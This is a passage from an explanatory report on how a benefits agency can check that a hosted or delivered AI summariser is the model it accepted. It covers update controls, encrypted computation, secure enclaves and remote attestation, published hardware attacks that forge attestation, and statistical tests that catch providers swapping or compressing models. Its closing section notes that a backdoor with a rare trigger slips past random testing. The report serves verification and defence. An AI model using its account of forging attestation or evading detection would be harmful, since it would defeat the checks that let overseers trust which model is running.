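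If the update passes, two people approve it and add its hashes to a list of versions that the machines may load. A correctly configured machine would not load a version missing from the list, even if an intruder supplied one with the developer's genuine signature. If the update fails, the agency keeps the old version, but only while its key for that version still works. The contract should therefore stop the developer from forcing an update by letting the old key expire.

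The agency should also keep the old version after a successful update, together with its configuration and the software that runs it. The agency can then switch back within minutes if the new version has problems, or rerun a claim on the old version when a claimant appeals. Storing another 140 GB costs very little.

If version 3.2 fixes a security fault, an attacker might try to reinstall version 3.1, whose signature is still valid. The agency should remove a faulty version from the list of versions allowed on live machines and keep its archived copy on a separate machine for appeals.

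### Isolated networks

Some customers go further and disconnect the model's network from every other network. Staff carry updates in on a disk or send them through a device that passes data in only one direction. The developer then cannot change the model remotely, and an outside attacker has to get malicious software carried in or recruit an insider.

Signature checks still work on an isolated network. The Sigstore format stores the material needed for verification alongside the signature, and the agency can bring in a developer's public key by hand. The agency should run the check inside the isolated network, since an intruder could alter files checked on an outside computer before they reach the disk. Staff also have to bring in any notice of a stolen signing key, because the isolated machines can't receive it from outside.

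Isolation delays fixes. If staff bring in updates once a month, a security fix released the day after a transfer waits about a month before testing begins. An agency can arrange emergency transfers, but these leave staff less time to check the files.

The developer also cannot monitor the model, so the agency loses any help the developer normally gives in spotting account misuse or unusual rises in errors across its customers. The agency has to watch its own logs and report faults to the developer without sending claimants' medical details. Licence renewal is also awkward. The developer can send a signed licence file with an expiry date, but the machine checks that date against its own clock, which an administrator could turn back.

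For a benefits agency, the drawbacks of complete isolation may outweigh the benefits. The summariser must receive claim files from other systems and return summaries to caseworkers. The agency could get much of the benefit of isolation by blocking the model's machines from the internet and allowing only those internal connections. That would stop silent updates through the network, though an intruder elsewhere in the agency might still reach the model.

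### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. The server adds and multiplies encrypted numbers, and the decrypted result is roughly what it would have computed from the unencrypted ones. A benefits agency could send an encrypted claim to a hosted model and receive an encrypted summary that only the agency could read.

The method is still far too slow for long documents. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, roughly 100 words. On one NVIDIA B200 chip, the first token of the answer took 241 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds without encryption. Eight chips reduced the encrypted time to 43 seconds.

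Much of the computational overhead comes from the encryption scheme's limits. The scheme supports only addition, multiplication and shifting numbers along a list, so engineers have to approximate every other function with polynomials. Each encrypted number can also go through only so many multiplications before the server has to refresh it, and this prompt needed 5,890 refreshes. The weights would have filled 112 terabytes in the required format, but the team compressed them to just under one terabyte.

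In November 2026, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported processing a prompt of about the same length in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 21.6 seconds on eight NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 cards. Most of the single-chip improvement over Cerium seems to come from a better method of encrypted computation, because the two systems ran about equally fast on one H100 when both used Cerium's method. Even so, 94.5 seconds is about 3,000 times the time Jayashankar and colleagues measured on an H100 without encryption.

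Jayashankar and colleagues suggest using encrypted inference for work that can wait, such as reviewing documents overnight. Benefit claims might qualify, but at 21.6 seconds per claim, producing only the first token of each summary would take 2.4 hours for 400 claims. That assumes each claim is 100 words long. Real claim files are much longer, and the summariser in this example has almost nine times as many weights as the model timed.

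Homomorphic encryption also would not solve the agency's tampering problem. Jayashankar and colleagues state that it does not by itself guarantee a correct computation, so a dishonest server could run a different model on the encrypted claim. These systems also do not hide the weights. The system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 366.4 seconds on one H100, and the paper states that it does not protect the weights.

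A developer could in principle encrypt the weights of a delivered copy in this way and keep the key. This would take even more computation, and each summary would be encrypted under the developer's key. The agency would have to send every summary to the developer for decryption, losing much of the privacy and independence it gained by running the model itself.

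## Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A secure enclave is a much faster alternative to computing on encrypted data. The machine decrypts the claim and the weights and works on them normally, but in a part of the hardware that its operator is not supposed to be able to open. This typically slows a well-configured model by only a few per cent. An enclave can also let customers who don't hold the weights check, every time they connect, that the host is still running the model they tested.

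### How an enclave protects a running model

A cloud host usually runs many customers' virtual machines on one server. A program called the hypervisor divides the server among them, and on an ordinary server it can read and change each machine's memory. Anyone who controls the hypervisor could copy a claimant's medical letters or alter the weights while the summariser is working. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for running language models in enclaves, points out that a company that offers the model and also owns the servers controls both the hardware and the software, and can read every request.

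Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are server processor technologies that turn a whole virtual machine into an enclave. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain, so the hypervisor sees only scrambled data. The processor must also stop the hypervisor from secretly rearranging that memory. On Intel processors, trusted firmware prevents this by managing the tables that record where each virtual machine's memory is. AMD processors keep a table of which virtual machine owns each block of memory and reject changes that conflict with it.

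Intel's earlier technology, SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Early versions could use only a little memory and needed specially written software, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* by MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. Enclaves that contain a whole virtual machine can run ordinary software, so they are more practical for a large language model.

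Most of a model's arithmetic takes place on a separate chip, the GPU, so the protection has to extend there. NVIDIA built support for this into its H100 and newer Blackwell GPUs. The processor's enclave encrypts the weights and the claim before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own private memory with its debugging features switched off. The GPU also produces its own signed evidence of its state. If the model is too large for one GPU, the links between GPUs need protection too.

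Some AI chips lack these features. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the developer Anthropic, describes a workaround in which only the processor's enclave may use the chip. The data still crosses to the chip unencrypted, and the paper calls this approach "not airtight".

### Attestation step by step

An enclave is of little use to the benefits agency unless the agency can tell, from a distance, that it is talking to one. Remote attestation provides this evidence. Before the agency sends its first claim of the day, its software would go through these steps:

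1. It generates a fresh random number and sends it to the enclave.
2. The hardware provides a measurement, which is a set of hashes it took of the software as the enclave started.
3. The enclave creates a temporary session key. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and the public half of the session key.
4. The agency's software follows a chain of certificates from that signature to the chip maker. It also checks that the firmware is up to date and that debugging is off.
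5. It compares the measurement with a published reference, which is the value that the approved software should produce.
6. If everything matches, it encrypts the claim so that only the holder of the session key can read it, and sends it.

The random number stops the host from reusing a report it saved earlier, when the right software was running. The session key is meant to stop the host from attesting with one machine and summarising claims on another.

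Tying attestation to an encrypted connection may give weaker protection than it appears to. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing this. None prevented attacks in which a customer verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data for a malicious one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The problem affected working products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI.

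Attestation also lets a developer decide which machines can decrypt its weights. The developer stores the weights encrypted, and a key server releases the decryption key only to an enclave that passes the checks. When the agency runs a delivered copy, this prevents its administrators from copying the weights out of ordinary memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* argues that attestation must be mutual, because a false enclave could harm both the developer and the customer.

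Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the key server is one of the cloud host's own services, an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud account could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights. The developer can run its own key server instead, but then has to build it securely. A third option is to put the key server inside the enclave, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's top two security levels as effectively requiring this.

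### Recognising a model without seeing it

The measurement in step 2 does not necessarily identify the model. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the software in the enclave is a generic loader that fetches encrypted weights, decrypts them and runs them. The same loader can run many models, so its measurement would stay the same if the developer replaced version 3.1 of the summariser with version 3.2 or with a compressed copy.

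For the signed report to cover the model, the loader has to hash the weights as it reads them and include the hash in the report. The agency then checks both the loader's measurement and the hash of the weights. Alternatively, the developer can build the expected hash into the loader, which refuses any other file. The loader's measurement then changes with every new model, so the agency would need a new reference value for each update.

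The agency can record the hash of the weights on the day it runs its old claims through the service, so it doesn't need anyone to supply the hash. From then on, it can refuse to send claims to an enclave that reports a different one. The developer reveals nothing useful, because nobody can work back from a hash to the weights. A customer of a hosted service can therefore make nearly the same check as one that has the file on its own disk.

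Remote attestation would detect a compressed model, which rerunning 300 old claims could not reliably do. The attested hash changes as soon as the developer loads the compressed file, even if the summaries are just as good. The loader hashes the weights only when the enclave starts, and after that the agency compares one short string per connection. The result stays valid between restarts as long as the enclave stops others from changing its memory.

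Mathematical proofs can also show which model produced an answer, and they need no special hardware, but MIRI notes that they slow inference by several orders of magnitude.

### What attestation does not cover

Attestation identifies the software, and also the weights if the loader hashes them. It doesn't show whether either is safe or works properly. If the model had a backdoor when the agency accepted it, the hash will still match at every daily check.

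Attestation also covers only the components someone chose to measure. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a loader that receives requests from a separate API server, which turns each prompt into tokens and handles most of the request logic. Anthropic calls the security of that server equally important but does not describe it. If the system prompt were added on that server, an employee could edit it without changing the loader's measurement or the hash of the weights. The agency would need the API server to attest as well, with a hash of the configuration in its report.

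Anthropic's loader also accepts any AI chip program that the company's build server has signed after several engineers have reviewed the code. This lets Anthropic improve its software often without weakening the secrecy of the data. But a newly approved program could run the same weights at lower precision without changing a report that covers only the loader and the stored weights. An agency that wants the model to stay the same should therefore ask for the report to identify the programs and the numerical precision too.

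The agency has to keep its list of accepted measurements up to date. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers could restart an old loader with a known flaw and break into it, because key servers that still accept its measurement would give it the decryption key. The agency's own software could likewise accept claims that rely on an outdated measurement.

A further problem is what the reference measurement stands for. It is only a hash, so someone has to establish that the software behind it doesn't leak claims or misreport the weights. Reading the source code isn't enough, because whoever compiles it could add something. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties be able to audit the source code, and suggest three ways to connect it to the program that runs:

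- A reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the same file. The agency's auditor could compile it and compare the hashes.
- Binary analysis, in which specialists compare the finished program with the source.
- A program built and checked by a third party or an open-source project, so that neither the developer nor the host controls it.

A reproducible build is probably the best of these for the agency, because an auditor can repeat the check at each release without relying on anyone's judgement.

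### Services built on enclaves

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says the system aims to extend the security of Apple's devices to its servers and keep users' personal data inaccessible to others. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version, which the programmer Willison (2024) thought was among the most impressive parts of the plan. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools it released for outsiders to study the system.

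In *PCC* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits praised the use of enclave hardware but objected that Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. A user who wanted protection from Apple would therefore have to trust Apple's claims about its own chips.

Apple has since extended the service to Google's cloud, on Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, components that an attacker could abuse to steal user data now rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so one company's signature is no longer enough. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the service and plans to give researchers access to live machines running in a research mode. It said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview period.

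This answers part of Trail of Bits' objection. But Apple's devices trust any software Apple approves, and Apple's published commitments are more about protecting users' data than keeping a model unchanged. A benefits agency that bought a similar service could expect good protection for its claimants' letters, but would still have to ask about the hash of the weights.

Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, also aims to protect users' data. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), attestation verifies servers that use AMD's SEV-SNP before phones connect through them. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, run the models. The Hacker News (2025) lists further protections, including the removal of remote command-line access to the TPU machines.

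Outsiders have had less opportunity to check Google's system. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy that Google hired, spent 100 person-days reviewing the architecture, the TPU platform and other components. The review did not cover the SEV-SNP confidential computing platform, on which the attestation of those AMD servers depends. NCC found that the timing of traffic through one component could reveal a user's identity under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because many people share the system. Google calls the audit a first step and says it plans to add ways for others to verify the system independently.

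Anthropic's work covers both users' data and weights, but in June 2025 the company presented it as an early sketch, not a product. For the time being, it relied on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisors. It noted that the key server ultimately determines which machines count as trusted, and said it was exploring arrangements in which other parties check the code and run their own key servers. An independent key server would help the benefits agency because Anthropic could then not approve a new loader alone.

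Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, offers a service closer to what the agency would buy. Its *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the service, Model Vault Encrypted, which runs the model in a confidential virtual machine. Intel's attestation service checks the evidence and confirms that the encryption key belongs to that machine, and the customer can inspect the result before sending any data. Intel is independent of Cohere and the cloud host, but if the machine uses TDX, Intel is vouching for its own processor.

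| Design | Protects users' data? | Protects weights? | Who outside can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Yes | Not a stated aim | Researchers can inspect the published software |
| Google Private AI Compute | Yes | Not a stated aim | NCC Group reviewed most of it; wider checks were planned at launch |
| Anthropic's research design | Yes | Yes | Independent key servers under study |
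| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Yes, from the host | From the host, while in the enclave's memory | Customers, through Intel's attestation service |

All four focus on secrecy. An enclave built for secrecy can also provide most of the evidence the agency needs about integrity, but only if the supplier includes the weights and configuration in the attestation report and lets customers read it.

### What an enclave costs in speed

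*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) ran whole language models inside enclaves and found overheads of about 4–5% with Intel's SGX, 5–10% with TDX and 4–8% on an H100 GPU.

The performance loss from confidential computing depends heavily on the set-up. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work on one server with the protection on and then off. With protection on, a well-configured system with B200 GPUs processed about 1–3% less, while unmodified standard software processed 30–40% less. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in the lower figure, but their paired design is good and they also published the higher figure.

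They attribute the loss to two causes. The first is a fixed delay each time the processor and the GPU exchange data, which matters less when the GPU handles many requests together. The second is the encryption of traffic between GPUs, and its effect grows with the share of time the GPUs spend exchanging data. The protection did not reduce the GPU's memory or computing speed.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reported less favourable results. It tested two smaller models on a single H100 and found a delay that users would notice and a steady loss of throughput. It recommends that operators measure each model under load before deciding how many machines to buy, because the performance loss varies between models.

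Suppose the agency's server can summarise 100 claims an hour without protection, so 400 claims take four hours. A 3% loss of speed would add about seven minutes. A 40% loss would add two hours and forty minutes, which might still be acceptable if the summaries run overnight. The agency can also reduce the fixed overhead by processing claims in batches. Speed is no longer a strong reason to reject enclaves for this kind of work, although the delay might matter more for a live chatbot.

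### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers have repeatedly broken secure enclaves. Several of the most serious attacks use an interposer, a small device fitted between the processor and its memory. These attacks are inexpensive but require physical access to the server.

Two such attacks appeared in autumn 2025: WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Both target servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, and Intel accepts that both could expose SGX attestation keys. The Battering RAM device cost about $50, SecurityWeek reported. In October 2025, the WireTap researchers extended their work to the newer DDR5 memory with TEE.fail, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to CyberInsider. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also has to compromise the core of the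 operating system, after which the attack takes about three minutes.

Stolen attestation keys are especially damaging to the agency's check because whoever has one can sign a report with any measurement, including the one the agency expects. SecurityWeek reported that the TEE.fail researchers could also use such keys to defeat NVIDIA's protection and run AI workloads without an enclave. The agency would see a valid signature and the right measurement and hash, even though somebody else could read and change what was running on the machine.

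In September 2026, researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed an attack that interferes with memory directly. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts costing $159, excluding labour and development. The attacker needs brief physical access to the server and control of its software. The attack exploits the lack of freshness, the guarantee that memory holds the latest value written to it. Intel and AMD left freshness out of their server enclaves because it is hard to provide for large amounts of memory. On Intel TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, and it passed attestation.

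The researchers could also read another customer's protected memory, but only in TDX's default mode. A stronger optional mode prevented this but not the forged attestation. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop was the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited.

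Other attacks don't require physical access. In January 2026 researchers at Germany's CISPA centre published StackWarp, which lets a malicious host run its own code inside an AMD enclave. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and had released updates for most affected server processors the year before, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). In April a team at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which gave a malicious host full access to an enclave's memory and let it forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack worked every time.

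| Attack | What the attacker needed | What failed | Chip maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access | Secrecy of Intel SGX, including attestation keys | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access; $50 device | Secrecy and integrity of Intel SGX | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Secrecy of Intel and AMD enclaves, including attestation keys | Out of scope |
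| DDRop (2026) | Brief physical access and control of the server's software; $159 in parts | Integrity of memory; attestation on Intel TDX | Out of scope |
| StackWarp (2026) | Control of the host's software | Integrity of AMD SEV-SNP | Updates |
| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the host's software | Secrecy, integrity and attestation of AMD SEV-SNP | Updates |

Chip makers usually fix flaws that attackers can exploit through software, but the fixes take time. The Hacker News (2026) reported that, for two more attacks on SEV-SNP, Mior and Skyfall, AMD dated its first fixes 12 August 2026 but planned to send server makers the remaining firmware only in November and December. The agency can check in step 4 whether the host has installed an update. That check might not help against the attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which used software alone to extract the secret from which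 one generation of AMD processors derives its attestation keys. Someone with that secret could presumably sign a false report that the firmware was fully up to date.

Some attacks only leak information. The TDXRay attack, published in 2026, lets a malicious host infer data from how an enclave uses memory it shares with other programs. Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the enclave can prevent this by following Intel's guidance. The benefits agency should ask whether the loader follows that guidance, because the attack could expose claimants' medical details.

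### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD said their enclaves were never meant to resist the interposer attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated an earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) stated that the company planned no mitigations. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, both companies responded similarly to DDRop, which has no simple software fix.

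The companies have a point, since they published these limits before the attacks and an interposer has to be installed in person. Most hosts also lock their server rooms and record who enters. An enclave still protects against everyone who can log in to the host's systems as an administrator, a much larger group than the people who can physically reach the servers.

But a customer usually buys an enclave for protection from the host, and the host controls physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list the people who might install an interposer: data-centre staff and contractors, someone who tampers with the hardware in transit, and a government that compels access. Two of the six threats to the agency's model were an administrator at the host and a government acting through the host, so this exclusion removes part of the protection the agency wanted. Vendors can still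 choose to fix attacks they exclude. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records fixes for one physical attack that fell outside the company's threat model.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND wanted models with dangerous capabilities to have enclaves with protection against physical attacks. The four interposer attacks suggest that the Intel and AMD server enclaves tested so far do not meet that condition.

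An attacker who has extracted an attestation key from any genuine processor of the right type, perhaps in a server bought for the purpose, could use it to forge attestation reports for a machine outside the host's data centres. The agency can make this harder by accepting reports only from processors that the host has registered as being in those data centres. Apple's hardware ledger could support a check of this kind, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre. Checking the processor's identity would not stop an insider who works in one of the host's data centres.

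With a delivered copy, the agency controls the building. An interposer attack by its staff would mainly threaten the developer, who could lose the weights. Developers worried about theft may therefore be reluctant to rely on an enclave in a customer's server room, even though the agency would be safer from tampering there.

### Who must still be trusted

The chip maker signs the top of the certificate chain, so the agency has to trust that the company designed the enclave properly and protects its signing keys. A government with authority over the chip maker might try to compel it to certify a false enclave. SC Media reported that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, is among those that have questioned whether confidential computing can make European customers truly independent of foreign suppliers. Requiring evidence from two unrelated vendors, as Apple does, would force someone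 to corrupt both to pass off a false enclave.

The agency also has to trust whoever controls the building, at least not to open the servers. An auditor can inspect access records and look inside a sample of machines, but someone who can install a device in minutes can also remove it before an announced visit.

The party that sets the reference measurement may be the easiest of the three to overlook. If the developer writes and compiles the loader and publishes the reference without outside review, it could release a loader that runs the compressed weights but reports the hash of the originals. The processor would measure this loader correctly, the measurement would match the developer's new reference, and the agency would see the same hash it recorded at acceptance.

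A developer trying to save on computing costs would find this far easier than corrupting Intel or sending someone into a data centre with an interposer. If the agency can afford only one outside check, it should probably pay an auditor to read the loader's source code and reproduce the build. The auditor would then repeat both steps for each new version before the agency accepted its reference.

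## Checking from outside which model is answering

Many services offer no attestation. An agency using such a service can still send requests and study the answers for evidence of whether they come from the agreed model. This evidence is rarely conclusive, because a language model normally varies its wording when a request is repeated, and two different models can give the same answer.

Detecting a change means showing that the service behaves differently from a reference. Identifying a model means naming the one that answers, usually by matching it against a list of known models. Judging harm means checking whether the summaries have got worse. These tasks need different tests, and passing one test is little evidence that the service would pass the others.

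Identification tests and accuracy tests can give conflicting results, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They audited three "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models. When they requested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an identification tool recognised that model at all three resellers. Yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. At one reseller, the tool matched "GPT-4o-mini" to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen scored 42.93% and the real GPT-4o-mini 44.61%. A customer that used only the identification tool would have missed Gemini's low medical accuracy, and one that checked only science scores would probably have missed the GPT-4o-mini mismatch.

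### Comparing two sets of answers

The standard way to detect a change is a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to a trusted reference and to the service. If both run the same model with the same settings, the two sets of answers should differ only by chance.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a practical audit. They asked each model to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages for up to 50 tokens. They collected an average of ten continuations per fragment, or 250 from each side of the comparison.

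To measure the difference they used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a score for how similar two answers to the same prompt are, and their best-performing score essentially counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. Then:

MMD = (average score within the reference) + (average score within the service) − 2 × (average score between the two)

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If a reference answer and a service answer also agree at 12 positions, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they agree at only 9, it is 6.

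To check whether chance could explain a figure of 6, the tester can shuffle all 500 answers, split them into two random groups of 250 and recalculate the figure, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a figure of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the two sources differ. With this 5% threshold, an unchanged service fails the test about one time in 20.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real change. The median power against compressed and watermarked versions of five open models was 77.4%. It was much lower for the mildest compression, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. The test was also more likely than not to detect a model that Gao and colleagues had briefly trained on computer code, even though the prompts were unrelated to code.

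In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves one model) run by nine companies. All the endpoints served versions of Llama, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers could compare their answers with the genuine model's. Eleven endpoints gave answers that did not match those from the published weights at either of two accepted precisions. Perplexity ran four of those 11 and Amazon Bedrock three. Each audit cost less than $1.

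Percy Liang, who co-wrote the paper, also co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no audited company saw the results before publication. The code and data are public, so others can check them.

A failed test does not prove dishonesty or harm. The company may have compressed the model, added a watermark or set a sampling parameter wrongly. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model, for example, was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the MMD, the test's measure of this distance, accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps on a coding test. A benefits agency whose model failed the test would still have to check the summaries themselves.

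### Substitution by resellers

Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs in use across 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three resellers, and the identification tool matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one requested. Three more matched the requested model, but their answers were unusually far from that model's usual output. Two of the resellers answered requests for GPT-5 with text that most resembled the output of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

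To test how reliable these results were, they set up their own endpoints running known models. The identification tool wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false positive rate, fewer than one of the 11 failures should be a false positive, although production services may be harder to test than these endpoints. The two-sample test from Gao and colleagues missed 18.67% of the substitutions.

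These resellers are an extreme case, since 15 of the 17 were run by individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity. A government agency is unlikely to buy from one knowingly, but its integrator or a subcontractor might use a cheap reseller, so the agency should ask where the integrator gets its access.

It has become very cheap to test whether a reseller is serving the model it claims to. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using five simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as choosing a number, letter or colour. The answers help identify the model because one model may favour a particular number, for example, far more than another does. The tester asks each question 50 times, compares the answer frequencies with those from the developer's official service, and combines the five results so that one revealing question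 can outweigh four uninformative ones. For the four models costed in the paper, the 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

The experiment covered 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with each model substituted for each of the others. For the four models for which costs were calculated, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. But every substitute was a different model, so the result does not show how well the test would detect a compressed copy of the same model.

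A changed system prompt or sampling setting can also make the service fail the test. Miao and colleagues treat this as a weakness, because the model is still genuine. For the benefits agency it is partly an advantage, since the agency accepted the configuration along with the model, but a failed test does not show which of them has changed. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a two-sample test to a service's tool selections, which would be relevant if the summariser could search the agency's records.

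### Compressed models and mixed traffic

A compressed copy of a model is harder to detect than a different model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish a model from its compressed copy, using 10,000 texts from each. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In an earlier study with the same set-up, classifiers were right about 98% of the time when the texts came from different models.

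Other simple checks also failed. When asked its name, a model may give its family and developer, but it can't reliably report its size or precision, and a system prompt can make it name a different model. Compression barely changed benchmark scores. On a general-knowledge test, a 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 78.17% and its compressed copy scored 77.84%.

Cai and colleagues also tried the MMD test on smaller models with compressed weights, and its power stayed below 20%. This is hard to reconcile with the median power of 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported. That median also covers watermarking and heavier compression, which may explain part of the gap. An agency worried mainly about mild compression should probably expect a result nearer the lower figure.

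A provider can also send some requests to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. When Cai and colleagues tested larger models with only 20% of answers coming from a compressed copy, the MMD test flagged a substitution no more often than it would by chance.

Comparing answers word for word does not reliably show which model is answering, even when the temperature, the sampling setting for randomness, is zero. At that setting, a model should always pick the most likely token. But over 100 queries, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model. Different chips and software round numbers slightly differently, and once one word changes, the rest of the answer can change too.

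Cai and colleagues considered token probabilities the strongest evidence available from software alone. Before choosing each token, the model calculates a probability for every candidate, and even a small change to the weights shifts these probabilities. Some services return the highest few. In March 2025, OpenAI returned up to 20 per token, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none.

### Using the service's own past as the reference

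Most of these tests need a trusted copy of the model, or at least a trusted service that runs it. The customer of a closed model usually has neither, so it can only compare new answers with ones it collected earlier.

Samples from the week of acceptance are a reasonable reference for detecting later changes, because they come from the model the agency tested and accepted. The agency cannot use them to tell whether it received the right model in the first place. If the host had already compressed the weights, the agency would record the compressed model's behaviour as normal.

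If the host and the developer are separate companies, the agency may be able to get a second reference by sending the same prompts to the developer's own service. The two sets of answers may differ for innocent reasons, such as different chips or default settings, and the comparison would not detect a change the developer had made to the model everywhere.

Comparing a service's current outputs with its earlier ones can cost almost nothing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the method averages the logarithm of each token's probability over each of two periods, then takes the average gap between them. Shuffling the samples between the periods shows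 whether chance could explain the gap. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single extra step of training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply, so most of the 37 remain unconfirmed. The method also needs token probabilities, which only 23% of working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned.

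*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the words of the answer. It searches for "border inputs", prompts on which two tokens tie for first place. The model gives each token a score z, and at temperature T the probability of a token is proportional to e^(z/T). If two tokens have equal scores, each appears half the time. If a small change to the weights then raises one score by 0.01, that token's share rises only to 50.25% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.001, the gap in z/T becomes 0.01 / 0.001 = 10, so the token appears more than 99.99% of the time, and a prompt that used to produce two different answers now almost always produces one.

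To find border inputs, the tester sends many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues then sampled five such prompts 50 times each as a baseline, and three times each at every later check. If a prompt is evenly split between two answers and the model has not changed, three samples will still all be the same a quarter of the time, so one prompt is not enough. All five prompts would give three identical answers by chance in only about one check in a thousand.

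The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. Hourly monitoring would have cost $0.52 per endpoint a year. The method doesn't work everywhere. In a wider search, they found border inputs on only 78% of 131 endpoints, and some services hide the start of the model's output.

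Neither method can distinguish a new model from new chips or software. After an alert, the agency should therefore check the supplier's change log, if its contract provides for one. The agency can use an entry for that day to identify what to retest. If there is no entry, it has good grounds to demand an explanation.

### How many tests a rare change needs

Some changes affect only a few requests. Suppose a change affects a share f of them, and the agency would recognise it in any affected answer. One random test misses the change with probability 1 − f. The chance that n tests find it at least once is:

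1 − (1 − f)^n

If a change affects a fraction f of requests, the agency needs, as a rule of thumb, three divided by f random tests for about a 95% chance of finding it. That is 300 tests if f is 1%, and about three million if the change affects one request in a million. At 400 claims a day, three million tests would take more than 20 years, so random testing is practically useless against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

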